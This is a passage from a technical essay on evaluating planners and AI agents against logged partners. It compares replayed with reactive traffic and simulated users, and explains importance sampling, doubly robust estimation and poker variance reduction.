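For the ten planners with open-loop scores, the rank correlation between those scores and the results in learned traffic is about −0.2. For replay scores, it is 0.93. If learned traffic is a fair standard, replay is a decent way to rank planners and open-loop scoring is useless for it. This makes sense because replay, unlike open-loop scoring, lets a planner collide with things.

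### Who causes the collisions

*AETHER* separates the points a planner loses for its own mistakes from those it loses because a replayed car ran into it, which an average score lumps together. It tests four planners that steer from camera images, one of which also uses laser scans, in 55 scenes with three starting conditions each. Each planner faces the same scene with replayed and with reactive traffic, which gives 656 pairs of episodes, excluding a few technical failures. The reactive cars follow their recorded paths and speeds until something blocks them, then brake according to IDM.

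Between 39% and 47% of the replay episodes end in a collision, depending on the planner. In this test, a collision counts as the planner's fault unless its car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. By this standard, most of the collisions were not the planner's fault.

| Planner | At fault, replayed | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replayed | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
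| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All episodes | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Reactive traffic removes almost all the collisions that were not the planner's fault. Nearly all of those were rear-end collisions. The planner had braked hard (more than 4 meters per second squared) in the two seconds before impact in only 6% of them. Usually the planner was driving more slowly than the recorded human had, and the car behind kept to its recorded speed.

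The rule for assigning blame is lenient, though. A planner that drives very slowly for no reason on a clear road is not considered at fault when a replayed car hits it from behind. In reactive traffic, the car behind slows down, so the same bad driving causes no collision and results only in poor progress.

In *AETHER*, at-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139 when the traffic could react. This is an increase of 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +10, so there may be no real increase. Collisions rose for all four planners, but the planners drove the same scenes, so their results are not independent. The abstract's claim that replay is "under-counting collisions caused by the ego itself" (the "ego" is the tested car) is therefore stronger than the result supports.

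Even a real increase in collisions might come from denser traffic rather than from the vehicles' reactions, because the reactive mode adds vehicles when fewer than five moving ones are near the tested car.

The four planners ranked in the same order with replayed and reactive traffic, although the differences between adjacent ranks were too small to be reliable. The order may have stayed the same partly because the score falls to zero only for at-fault collisions, so the extra crashes in replay have little effect on it.

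In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) show what happens when the tested car is sure to depart from the log. They used a planner to generate alternative routes and speeds for the tested car in nuPlan scenes. They discarded those that stayed close to the recording, left the road or had little effect on other cars, and checked the rest by hand. In the resulting 2,636 scenes, the tested car might turn the other way, change lanes or stop where the human driver kept going.

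With replayed traffic, at least one car collides with the tested car in 83% of these scenes. Because the selection favored conflicts, this rate is a poor estimate of how often replay goes wrong in ordinary tests. But it does show that replay can fail badly when a planner takes a drivable route that merely differs from the recorded one.

### Two learned simulations disagree

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced nuPlan's rule-based cars with learned ones, using a diffusion model, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. Only the cars that interact most with the tested car react, while the rest still follow the log.

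Both teams used Test14-hard, a set of scenes in which PDM-Closed had done badly. Their results diverge with learned traffic but agree to within 1.4 points with rule-based traffic, so the tests were very similar in other respects.

| Planner | Rule-based traffic (Hagedorn and colleagues) | Rule-based traffic (Peng and colleagues) | Learned traffic (Hagedorn and colleagues) | Learned traffic (Peng and colleagues) |
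|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driver | 69 | 68.8 | 64 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 75.2 | 74 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 76.1 | 72 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 68.8 | 63 | 75.7 |
| IDM planner | 62 | 62.3 | 55 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 60.3 | 58 | 73.4 |
| GC-PGP | 43 | 42.8 | 41 | 46.1 |

Replacing the rule-based cars lowers PlanTF's score by 1 point in one simulation and raises it by 13 points in the other. PDM-Closed scores 16 points higher than PlanTF in the first simulation and 6 points lower in the second.

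The two learned simulations give PlanTF scores about 15 points apart. At least one of those scores must therefore differ from PlanTF's live score by more than 7 points. That error is larger than the average difference between replay and learned traffic in the first table, so we can't treat all of that average difference as replay error.

Hagedorn and colleagues find rule-based cars passive and cautious, which leaves planners large gaps to drive into. Peng and colleagues find them rigid and uncooperative at junctions, which penalizes planners that expect people to give way. Both accounts are reasonable and could be true in different scenes.

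Both teams also show that their learned cars resemble the recorded ones more closely than rule-based cars do. Over eight seconds, SMART's cars are on average 0.75 meters from their recorded positions, compared with 9.6 meters for IDM. The recorded human's high score in the second simulation also suggests this, since the recording can only do well if the traffic around it behaves much as it did originally. But these results are evidence of how well a model predicts people's responses to the logged driver, while the test requires predicting their responses to a different driver.

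*ReactSim-Bench* measures these two abilities separately. When SMART controls every vehicle, including the tested car, an average of 0.0125 cars per scene cause a collision with the tested car. When the tested car follows one of the alternative routes instead, the average is about eleven times higher, at 0.14, but still far below the 0.98 for replay.

Models that stay closest to the recordings do not always react best. A model called MTR strays further from recorded positions than one called CTG, but causes less than a quarter as many collisions when the tested car departs from the log.

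A planner trained with one kind of reactive partner can do worse with another. CaRL learned by trial and error among rule-based cars, and replacing them with SMART's cars lowers its score by only 3 points in the main test of Hagedorn and colleagues. In ten lane-change scenes with dense traffic, its score falls from 66 to 29. Ten scenes are too few to put much weight on the exact figures, but the drop matters because a planner most needs others to cooperate when changing lanes in dense traffic. Similarly, the Overcooked agents did well with their own copies and badly with people.

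### Scores that reward imitation

Even when all the cars can react, the recording may still influence the score, because some tests include rules about staying close to the human driver's path. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such rules on a planner that gives the recorded path little weight.

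One study ran a planner in 150 recorded scenes and compared its rule compliance with that of a replay of the human driver. Sixteen of the rules concern safety and traffic law and don't refer to the recording. On these, the planner complied almost exactly as often as the human, with an average difference of 0.04 percentage points. On the two rules tied to the recording, it was 10.1 points worse. The replayed human is the standard for those two rules, so no other driver can score higher on them.

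The planner drove somewhat worse than the human on some of the other sixteen rules, despite the near-zero average. Its compliance was 2.3 points lower for speed limits and 2.1 points lower for staying on drivable surfaces. A score that included path matching would greatly overstate how much worse it drove.

Hajieghrary and colleagues think scores change when traffic becomes more reactive partly because planners lose points for leaving the human's path, even when they drive sensibly. That path gets harder to follow as the other cars depart from the log. This could happen in *AETHER*, which measures progress against how far the recorded driver got in the same time. A planner that waits behind a car that has braked for it will fall behind that driver.

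I doubt that rewarding planners for matching the recorded path explains much of the drop in scores that Hagedorn and colleagues found when they replaced rule-based cars with learned ones. For learned planners, the parts of the score that fell most were progress, comfort, distance from collisions and at-fault collisions, and only progress could plausibly depend on the recorded path. Imitation planners should do best on rules that reward matching that path, but their scores fell more on average than those of rule-based planners.

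### Conversations with a frozen user

A user and a chatbot cooperate more closely than two drivers do, because they are trying to solve the user's problem together. *TurnFlow* contains 490 such problems. In each, the user reveals facts and constraints over several turns and ends with a request that a careful assistant should adapt or question.

In one scenario, the owner of a small bakery with two part-time employees wants to work with a nearby coffee shop. The plans grow to include daily 6 a.m. deliveries, a staffed counter in the shop, catering and subscription boxes, and the owner then asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the assistant must point out that the bakery can't do all this. A language model checks the final reply for required and forbidden points, and fixed rules turn its findings into a pass or a fail.

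The reactive user in *TurnFlow* is a program. After each reply from the assistant, it uses a language model to identify what the assistant did. It then applies fixed rules to choose the user's next move, such as correcting a mistake or supplying a missing fact, and uses a language model to write the message. The replayed user's messages come from an earlier conversation in which the logged teammate was the assistant.

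On 200 matched cases, the pass rates were:

| Method | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Grade only the final reply, after a fixed conversation | 32.5% |
| Replay frozen user turns | 35.0% |
| Reactive user | 36.5% |
| Give the facts in fixed templates | 43.5% |

The number of passes with replay and with the reactive user differs by three out of 200. An evaluator who saw only these averages would conclude that a reactive user was unnecessary. The templates make the test easier because they state every fact clearly and on schedule, whereas a simulated user may leave something out or phrase it vaguely.

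The next experiment, which gives a different result, uses scenarios in which one model passed and another failed, each talking to its own reactive user. The evaluator gives the second model the user turns from the first model's conversation and checks whether the verdict on that model changes. In another version, the second model also receives the first model's replies and writes only the final reply.

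| Material from the other model's conversation | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Verdicts that changed with the model's own earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns only | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| Everything before the final reply | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

About half the verdicts changed to match the result of the model that had produced the recording. The recorded user turns often helped the other model pass if the original model had passed, and often made it fail if the original model had failed.

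These percentages come only from pairs in which the two models had disagreed, so any changed verdict necessarily matched the other model's result. The experiment excluded conversations in which both models had passed or both had failed, and replay may change far fewer verdicts there. The percentages therefore don't show how often replay gives the wrong verdict overall.

Selection can also produce changes by chance, because a model that failed due to an unlucky reply may pass on a second attempt, whoever the user is. In the control, where a model received user turns from its own earlier conversation, only 3.6% of verdicts changed. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the changes, provided that the control conversations were similar.

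The paper doesn't state the number of pairs. The percentages are consistent with 22 and 26 changes out of 48 pairs in each direction, which would give a margin of error of about 14 points. Even at the low end of that margin, the rates would be many times higher than in the control.

Given the low rate in the control, these language models evidently don't vary enough between runs for fresh random choices to matter much, unlike the copy of the logged teammate in game 1. Replaying a user to the same model is therefore fairly safe, but an evaluator usually wants to test a new model.

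User turns replayed from a log probably contain hints about what the original assistant said. For example, a bakery owner might respond to a warning about the workload that only the original assistant gave. If that assistant was enthusiastic, the owner's replies may encourage the assistant being tested to keep planning.

An assistant's own earlier replies also affect its performance. *TurnFlow* put all the user's information into a single message for 320 cases that models had consistently failed. The models then passed about half of them. In many cases, they could solve the problem, but their earlier replies had led them to a bad plan.

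This complicates tests such as *Audio MultiChallenge* that grade only the last reply, because the tested model has to continue a conversation containing another assistant's promises and mistakes. These tests measure whether the model can finish that conversation well, which is a different skill from handling one from the start.

Changing the language model behind the reactive simulated user altered pass rates by at most 4 points on a sample of 100 scenarios, so the results don't depend heavily on that choice. But the scenarios and the rules for choosing the user's next move stayed the same, so this was a much smaller change than replacing one traffic simulation with another. Real users might still behave differently from every version of the simulated user.

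### Accurate averages, wrong verdicts

In these experiments, replay sometimes overrated planners and sometimes underrated them, and the error an evaluator sees can depend on the measure. Compared with SMART's traffic, replay gave higher scores to eleven planners and lower scores to two. Yet in *AETHER*, replay produced about 28 more not-at-fault collisions per 100 episodes than reactive traffic did. Replay would therefore seem too harsh to an evaluator who counted every collision, but too lenient to one who used nuPlan's score.

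In conversation, replay turned failures into passes and passes into failures at similar rates, which could leave the average almost unchanged. To apply these rates to an invented example, suppose two models, A and B, each pass 40 out of 100 scenarios. Both pass the same 20, and each passes another 20 that the other fails. An evaluator records A's users and replays them to B. If nothing changes where the two models agreed, about 9 of B's failures become passes and about 11 of its passes become failures. B's score drops by less than 2 points, from 40% to about 38%, even though 20 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

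Replay can also hide a difference between two models by moving one model's score toward that of the model that made the recording. Suppose instead that, out of 100 scenarios, A passes 30 that B fails, B passes 10 that A fails, and both pass another 20. With reactive users, A scores 50% and B scores 30%. If the evaluator replays A's users to B, B's score rises to about 38%, which cuts A's lead from 20 points to 12. If the evaluator replays B's users to A, A's score falls to about 38% and its lead to 8 points.

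## Reweighting recorded episodes by importance sampling

When an evaluator replays a bakery owner's messages to a new assistant, those messages are still reactions to the old one. Reweighting avoids this mismatch because it doesn't insert the tested agent's actions into the recording. Instead, the evaluator leaves each episode unchanged and gives it more weight if the tested agent was likely to act as the logged teammate did, and little or no weight otherwise. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*.

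### Deriving the weight

Write teammate(a | s) for the probability that the logged teammate takes action a in state s, and agent(a | s) for the tested agent's probability. The chance of a particular recorded episode is the product of the chances of everything that happened in it:

P_log = P(s₁) × teammate(a₁ | s₁) × human(b₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁, b₁) × … × teammate(a_T | s_T) × human(b_T | s_T)

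With the tested agent in the logged teammate's place, the chance of the same episode is

P_agent = P(s₁) × agent(a₁ | s₁) × human(b₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁, b₁) × … × agent(a_T | s_T) × human(b_T | s_T)

The importance weight w is P_agent divided by P_log. The starting state and the rules of the kitchen are the same in both products, so they cancel. The human's terms cancel too, which leaves

w = [agent(a₁ | s₁) / teammate(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [agent(a_T | s_T) / teammate(a_T | s_T)]

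The evaluator therefore doesn't need a model of the human. The live score is the sum, over all possible episodes, of P_agent times the team return R. Since P_agent equals w × P_log, that sum is also an average over the log:

J_live = E_log[ w × R ]

With n recordings, the estimate is (w₁R₁ + … + w_nR_n) / n.

Zorzi and colleagues derive this weight for ad hoc teamwork. They start from the probability of the joint action, which is what the agent and its partners do together. They assume that partners behave the same whatever the agent's policy, which lets them split this probability into a term for the agent and a term for the partners. They also assume that partners have not changed since the recording, so the partners' terms in the numerator and denominator are equal and cancel.

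### What the person may react to

The first assumption allows the human's choice to depend on anything the teammate has already done, because the state s_t includes what has happened so far in the episode. It still holds, for example, if a cook gives up on a teammate after three failed handovers.

Bowling, Johanson and colleagues used the same cancellation in poker, where an opponent responds to every bet (*Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling*, 2008). They had to know the strategy of the player they were evaluating but not the opponent's. Jing and colleagues fix each partner's policy in their benchmark so that the partner can't adapt to the agent, but reweighting doesn't need that restriction.

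The method fails if the person reacts to who the teammate is. Suppose that people in game 1 follow another person to a pot with probability 0.9 but follow a program with probability only 0.6. A reweighted human-human log then gives 0.9 for a program whose live score is 0.6, and adding recordings makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong estimate. This is a practical worry because some people do treat programs differently. However, the weights still allow for a person who starts out neutral and decides after several odd moves that the teammate must be a machine, because that person is reacting to actions.

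If two people play five games in a row, the partner's choices in the fifth depend on what the teammate did in the first four. To estimate how people would do in their fifth game with the tested agent, an evaluator therefore has to treat all five games as one long episode. Weighting only the fifth game estimates how people would do if they played four games with the logged teammate and then the fifth with the agent.

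### The two pot games again

In game 1, the logged teammate went to pot A 80% of the time. To evaluate an agent that always goes to B, importance sampling gives a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5 to the 20% of episodes in which the teammate went to B, and 0 to the rest. The pair met in 90% of those episodes, so the estimate is 0.2 × 5 × 0.9 = 0.9. This is the correct live score, whereas replay gave 0.26.

The cost is that four-fifths of the log goes to waste. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*:

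n_eff = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²)

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is n. If k recordings have equal weights and the rest have weight 0, n_eff is k. A hundred recordings of game 1 therefore give an n_eff of about 20 for the agent that always goes to B.

| Game and agent | Weights | Estimate from a large log | Live score | Effective share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, always A | 1.25 for 80% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 80% |
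| Game 1, always B | 5 for 20% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| Game 1, copy of the logged teammate | 1 for every episode | 0.9 | 0.9 | 100% |
| Game 2, signals and goes to A | 1 for every episode | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Game 2, silent, goes to either pot | 0 for every episode | none | 0.5 | 0% |

Small logs can give impossible estimates. Suppose that in 100 recordings of game 1 the teammate happened to choose B 25 times instead of the expected 20, and the pair met in 23 of those. The estimate for always-B is then 5 × 23 / 100 = 1.15, although no pair can score more than 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n gives 115 / 125 = 0.92. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes this *weighted* version as less variable than the plain one but slightly biased, with a bias that disappears as the log grows.

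No reweighting of the log can evaluate the silent agents in game 2, because the logged teammate signaled in every episode and the log contains nothing about how people behave without a signal. Importance sampling requires overlap, meaning that the logged teammate must have some chance of taking any action the agent might take. The agent doesn't have to match everything the teammate does, since episodes in which the teammate did something the agent never would get a weight of 0.

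Partial failure is harder to notice than complete failure. For example, an agent might signal half the time and go to A either way. Every recording then gets a weight of 0.5, because the agent would have signaled with probability 0.5 and the teammate always did. The plain estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the weighted estimate is 0.8, but the live score is halfway between 0.8 and 0.5, or 0.65. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem, because equal weights make the whole log look usable. The average weight does reveal it, since it should be close to 1 but is 0.5 because half of what the agent does is missing from the log.

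Bowling and colleagues used one poker program's hands to evaluate two others, but the overlap was incomplete because the first program never played some of the possible lines. For one of the two evaluated programs, estimates using the basic weights were off by an average of 159 millibets per hand, give or take 40. (A millibet is a thousandth of the smaller fixed bet.) Strong players aim to win about 50 millibets per hand, roughly a third of that error.

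The best remedy is to plan for overlap before recording anything. If the logged teammate in game 2 had stayed silent in a random 5% of episodes, silent play would get a weight of 20 in those episodes and the estimate would converge to 0.5. Each silent episode lowers the team's score by 0.3 points on average, so the precaution lowers the average score by 0.015 points per episode. This only works when the logged teammate is a program or a person following instructions. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which studies people whom an AI can influence, assumes a log that covers both the AI's possible actions and the resulting changes in human behavior. Recordings made for another purpose are unlikely to meet that assumption.

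### One decision at a time

Reweighting works best when an episode consists of a single decision. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested programs that choose which story to feature on Yahoo's front page. For some visitors, the site picked the story at random from about 20 candidates and logged whether the visitor clicked. To test a new program, the evaluator keeps only the visits where the program would have picked the same story. The program's estimated click rate is the click rate among those visits.

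Li and colleagues call this method "replay". It is quite different from replaying a partner, because every visitor in the retained data responds to a story they actually saw. It is importance sampling with two possible weights. With K stories, a match has a weight of K and a mismatch has a weight of 0, so on average 1/K of the log is kept. Out of 40 million visits and clicks recorded over ten days, about 2 million remained usable, and the estimated click rates were very close to those on the live site.

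Visitors' memory complicated even this evaluation. On the live site, returning visitors saw the same leading story repeatedly and became less likely to click on it, while visitors in the random log usually saw a different story each time. Li and colleagues dealt with this by counting consecutive views of one story as a single visit.

Programs that learn as they go are also harder to evaluate. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that discarding most of the log in effect speeds up time, because the program learns from only one visit in K while the news goes stale at its normal pace. An agent that adapts to its partner would face the same problem if an evaluator gave it only the matching fragments of a log, because the partner would seem to change between fragments.

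### Four hundred decisions

An Overcooked test has 400 decisions. Suppose that the tested agent is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in a given state, and that the logged teammate takes that same action with probability 0.95 at every timestep. The chance that a recording matches the agent throughout is

0.95⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000012

or about one in 800 million. With 16 recordings, about as many as the Overcooked log has for each kitchen, an evaluator could expect one full match only if episodes lasted no more than 54 timesteps. Even 0.95 is probably generous.

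Agents that act at random also have this problem. Suppose that at every timestep the teammate chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the agent chooses between them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared ratio is 0.6² / 0.5 + 0.4² / 0.5 = 1.04, so over 400 timesteps the average squared weight is 1.04⁴⁰⁰, or about 6.5 million, and the effective share of the log is about one in 6.5 million. Jiang and Li note that the variance of these estimates easily grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

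Long episodes also made the bound on replay error uninformative, but replay still produces a plausible score, with an error of unknown size and direction. Reweighting long episodes instead produces no score, or one based on a single recording, and evaluators can usually detect this from the effective sample size.

An evaluator could shorten the product by counting decisions in larger units, such as "fetch an onion" or "deliver the soup". If an episode has 20 of these and the teammate makes the agent's choice 80% of the time, about one recording in 87 matches the agent's choices throughout. This assumes that the agent does each job much as the logged teammate did, or that the partner doesn't mind the difference. An agent that got in its partner's way while fetching onions would get the same weight as one that kept clear.

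### Shorter products and better guesses

*Per-decision weights* shorten the product by ignoring the future. The points earned at timestep t can't depend on what the agent does later, so the evaluator multiplies them by only the first t ratios:

estimate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_Tr_T, where w_t is the product of the ratios up to timestep t

Per-decision weighting leaves the average unchanged, because the ratios after each reward multiply to 1 on average. In the example with a match probability of 0.95, a soup delivered at timestep 60 needs a match over 60 timesteps, which occurs in about one recording in 22. A soup delivered at timestep 120 needs a match over 120 timesteps, which occurs in only one recording in 470. An evaluator can therefore learn something about the first soup from per-decision weights, but almost nothing about the rest of the game. Jiang and Li report that researchers consider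 the weighted form of this method the most practical of the pure importance sampling estimates.

The *doubly robust estimator* adds a prediction. Let Q̂(s, a) be a model's guess at the points still to come if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy, and let V̂(s) be the average of these guesses over the agent's possible actions. Working backwards from the end of the episode, the evaluator computes

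estimate_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × [ r_t + estimate_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ]

where ρ_t is the ratio agent(a_t | s_t) / teammate(a_t | s_t). The estimate starts from the prediction, and the weights apply only to the amount by which the prediction was wrong.

Take always-B in game 1 with a model that predicts 0.8 points, which is too low. The episodes in which the teammate went to A have a weight of 0 and contribute the prediction, 0.8. When the teammate went to B and the human followed, the contribution is 0.8 + 5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.8. When the human went elsewhere, it is 0.8 + 5 × (0 − 0.8) = −3.2. The average over all episodes is

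0.8 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 1.8 + 0.02 × (−3.2) = 0.9

so the weights have corrected the model's mistake. With 100 recordings, the standard error is about 0.07, compared with 0.19 for the plain estimate.

A perfect model would hardly improve on this, because the remaining error comes from the human, who fails to follow one time in ten. Jiang and Li show that the doubly robust estimator removes only the variation due to the logged teammate's random choices. If the environment is unpredictable, the variance can stay large even with perfect predictions. In human-AI coordination, the environment includes a person, so a good deal of the variation remains.

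The estimate is called doubly robust because, when the evaluator has to model both the logged teammate's probabilities and the points to come, it is right with enough data if either model is right. It doesn't protect against missing overlap. For the silent agents in game 2, every weight is 0, so the doubly robust estimate is just the model's prediction of the points to come, which nothing in the log can correct.

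### When the logged teammate was a person

With a human-human log, the evaluator has to fit a model of the logged teammates to get the probabilities in the denominators of the weights. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that using estimated probabilities often makes the result more accurate, even when the true ones are available. In the small log of game 1, for example, the teammate's true probability of choosing B was 0.2, but B came up in 25 of the 100 recordings. Using the observed frequency of 0.25 changes the weight from 5 to 4 and the estimate from an impossible 1.15 to 0.92. The fitted probabilities correct for luck in the teammate's choices because they reflect how often each choice appears in the log.

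Hanna and colleagues worked with small grid worlds and simulated robots, and their guarantee holds only if the model is flexible enough to represent the true policy. This is difficult with people because their habits differ. Suppose that half of the people in a log always walk clockwise around the kitchen and the other half always walk the opposite way. A model that uses only the current state gives clockwise a probability of 0.5 at each of ten steps, so it estimates the probability of a fully clockwise recording as 1 in 1,024, when the true probability is 1 in 2. In evaluating an agent that always goes clockwise, each such recording would then get a weight of 1,024 instead of 2.

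A model that also uses previous moves solves this problem, since after one clockwise step the next is certain. Hanna and colleagues found that letting the fitted policy depend on history could improve accuracy in large logs even when the true policy didn't depend on it. But a more flexible model needs more data, and one that fits the log too closely makes the estimate more variable. With so few recordings per kitchen, it is hard to fit a model that is flexible enough without memorizing the log.

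### What the players said to each other

So far, the log has contained everything that passed between the players. Suppose instead that it records only where they walked. Two people in one room are trying to meet at pot A or pot B, and the partner can't see where the logged teammate is going. The teammate chooses each pot half the time and says its name out loud, and the partner goes to the named pot with probability 0.9.

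A silent agent that always goes to A would score 0.5 in live play, because the partner has to guess. The logged teammate went to A half the time, so those episodes get a weight of 2 and the estimate is 0.5 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.9. The estimate is too high because those episodes benefited from speech that the log omits and the agent would never produce. The error is hard to notice because the average weight is 1, half the log is usable, and a larger log gives the same answer. If the log had included speech, the recorded action would have been "say A and go to A". The silent agent never does that, so all the weights would have been 0.

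The person who stays can also be the one who talks. If the partner announces a pot at random and the teammate follows 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.9 for an agent that ignores the announcement and always goes to A, but its live score is still 0.5. Here, recording the speech would fix the estimate. The announcement would be part of the state, and the log has the necessary overlap because the teammate sometimes went to A after hearing "B". Episodes in which the teammate went to A would get a weight of 1 / 0.9 after "A" and 1 / 0.1 after "B", which gives the correct score of 0.5.

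Glances, pointing and an agreement made before the recording began can have the same effect. In both examples the error favors an agent that communicates badly, and bad communication is the fault that a test of cooperation most needs to detect.

Missing information isn't always so harmful. The Yahoo log left out editorial rules that sometimes forced a story onto the page, which changed the live click rates by an unpredictable amount each day. Li and colleagues found that the rules affected competing programs about equally, so the estimates still compared the programs fairly. Poker logs often lack the cards of a player who folded. Without those cards, Bowling and colleagues could not prove that their estimates were unbiased, but one of their methods showed no significant bias in practice. Unrecorded talk is worse than either because it affects agents unequally. It raises the estimated score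 of a silent agent but not of an agent that would have said the same things as the logged teammate.

### Tests with simulated partners and with people

Zorzi and colleagues tested reweighting on three cooperative games. In Chain World, three players each choose 0 or 1. They advance along a row of ten states if all choose 0, return to the start for a small reward if all choose 1, and otherwise stay where they are. The second game is a version of blackjack in which two players share a hand and draw or stop only if they agree. In the third, level-based foraging, two players have to combine their strength to collect food.

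The method takes a log, a few candidate agents and a minimum standard, such as how often the players should agree. For each candidate, it uses doubly robust estimates to calculate a lower limit on how well the agent meets the standard, at 85% confidence in Chain World and 95% in the other two games. It then picks the candidate with the highest estimated return among those that pass. If none passes, it reports no solution.

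In Chain World, a simpler method that picked the candidate with the highest estimated return chose one below the standard in 10 to 25% of runs. The doubly robust method never did, and it found an acceptable agent about a quarter of the time with only 20 recorded episodes. The method that used per-decision weights without predictions also avoided bad choices, but mainly because it rarely chose any agent. In blackjack, where an episode has at most ten turns, the doubly robust method needed at least 5,000 episodes to choose any agent, and the per-decision method never chose one, even with 10,000. In foraging, which has 25 steps per episode, the doubly robust method succeeded in about 75% of runs when it had 10,000 episodes and used the looser of two ways of calculating the lower limit.

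Twenty episodes were enough in Chain World even though each lasts 200 steps. The predictions must have helped a lot, but they were made under favorable conditions. Zorzi and colleagues wrote the partners' rules by hand and gave the method the exact probabilities behind the logged agent's actions. They also gave it a list of possible rules that included the true ones, so it only had to pick the rules that best fitted the log. Nobody has such a list for people. Zorzi and colleagues argue that the list isn't essential, but when they tried neural networks and another standard learning method for predicting the points to come, the results were poor.

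The experiments are good evidence that the doubly robust estimator outperforms importance weights alone when partners are simple and data is plentiful. In a human-human Overcooked log, by contrast, the partners are complicated, the action probabilities are unknown, and there is very little data.

Singh and colleagues come closer to a test with people. They first tried importance sampling on Lunar Lander, a game in which a program lands a spacecraft without a human partner. They evaluated two groups of three agents, and the estimates ranked the agents correctly within each group. But the estimates were far off. All six fell between 53 and 68, while the true scores ranged from −211 to 139. When the groups are combined, the worst agent has a higher estimate than two better ones.

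For their human task, Singh and colleagues used a learned prediction of future points instead of weights. The person tracks a target, watches gauges, manages fuel tanks and answers radio calls, and the agent can take over one job at a time. They used recordings of nine people to decide what information the agent should receive and how to reward it, then tested the resulting agent live with 19 people. Compared with a simple rule-based assistant, it led to smaller tracking errors but nearly twice the failure rate in managing fuel (10.2% against 5.4%). They did not test the designs that scored lower on the log with live participants, so the study can't show whether the log ranked the designs correctly.

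### Taking luck out of poker

Poker researchers have made the most progress in getting usable estimates from few games. In experiments by Bowling and colleagues, basic importance weights were nearly useless. When the researchers evaluated one program using another program's hands, the worst case needed more than 2,000 times as many hands as an ordinary test to reach the same precision.

An opponent can't see a player's private cards, so would have bet the same way if the player had held different cards and made the same bets. Bowling and colleagues therefore used each recorded hand to evaluate all the private cards the player could have held, weighting each possibility by how likely the tested program was to make those bets with those cards. They combined this with a similar treatment of earlier chances to fold and a correction for lucky cards. The typical error over a 1,000-hand match fell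 from between 669 and 7,732 millibets per hand to between 58 and 90. That is lower than the 161 to 170 they got by letting a program play its own 1,000 hands and averaging its winnings.

The extra hands come from swapping information that the partner lacks. Both players in Overcooked see the whole kitchen, so there is no hidden information to swap.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) extended this work. It corrects a game's result for luck at every point where the evaluator knows the probabilities, including the deal and the tested agent's own random choices. At each such point, it adds the expected value before the deal or choice and subtracts the expected value after it. Suppose a Hanabi team can expect 22 points from a favorable deck and 18 from an unfavorable one, and both are equally likely. The expected score before the deal is 20, so a score of 23 with the favorable deck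 becomes 23 + 20 − 22 = 21. The corrections average zero even if the expected values are poor guesses, so they can't bias the result. In one form of poker, the method can cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. In a larger test with 15 poker-playing setups based on language models, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) report in *AV-AIVAT* that it reduced the variance by a median factor of 54.

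In these tests, the agent under evaluation played the games itself, so AIVAT reduces the number of hands a live study needs but doesn't replace the study. Before AIVAT existed, four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico over seven days and won by a large margin, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

AIVAT would probably reduce variance less in cooperative tasks, because it can't correct for the other player's choices without knowing how likely each one was. It can correct for the luck of the shuffle in poker and Hanabi, but Overcooked involves hardly any chance, so most of the variation between games with the same agent comes from the person.

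## Whether people treat an AI as they treated the logged teammate

The human's terms cancel out of an importance weight only if people would respond to the tested agent as they responded to the logged teammate. Replay and human proxies depend on the same condition. Let the *history* be everything a person has seen and done so far in an episode. The *stable-policy assumption* is that, for every history and every action b,

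human(b | history, tested agent) = human(b | history, logged teammate)

Someone who gives up on a program after one dropped onion, but on a person only after three, violates this assumption.

### The same error in all three methods

In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), 2,905 people played five short games online, with ChatGPT making the decisions for some of the players. In one game, two players try to make the same choice without communicating. In one version of the experiment, 483 people made one choice to match a human partner and one to match ChatGPT. The most popular option was "earth", which 64% picked for the human and 57% for ChatGPT.

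Suppose an evaluator uses a huge log of people playing this game with each other to test an agent that always picks "earth". Replay, reweighting and a perfectly fitted human proxy all give a success rate of 0.64, but the live score is 0.57. Replay should work perfectly here, because nobody sees the other player's choice before making their own. Its estimate is 0.64 because the recorded partners picked "earth" 64% of the time. Reweighting keeps the 64% of games in which the logged teammate picked "earth" and gives each a weight of 1 / 0.64, so the estimate is 0.64 × (1 / 0.64) × 0.64 = 0.64. The human proxy also picks "earth" 64% of the time.

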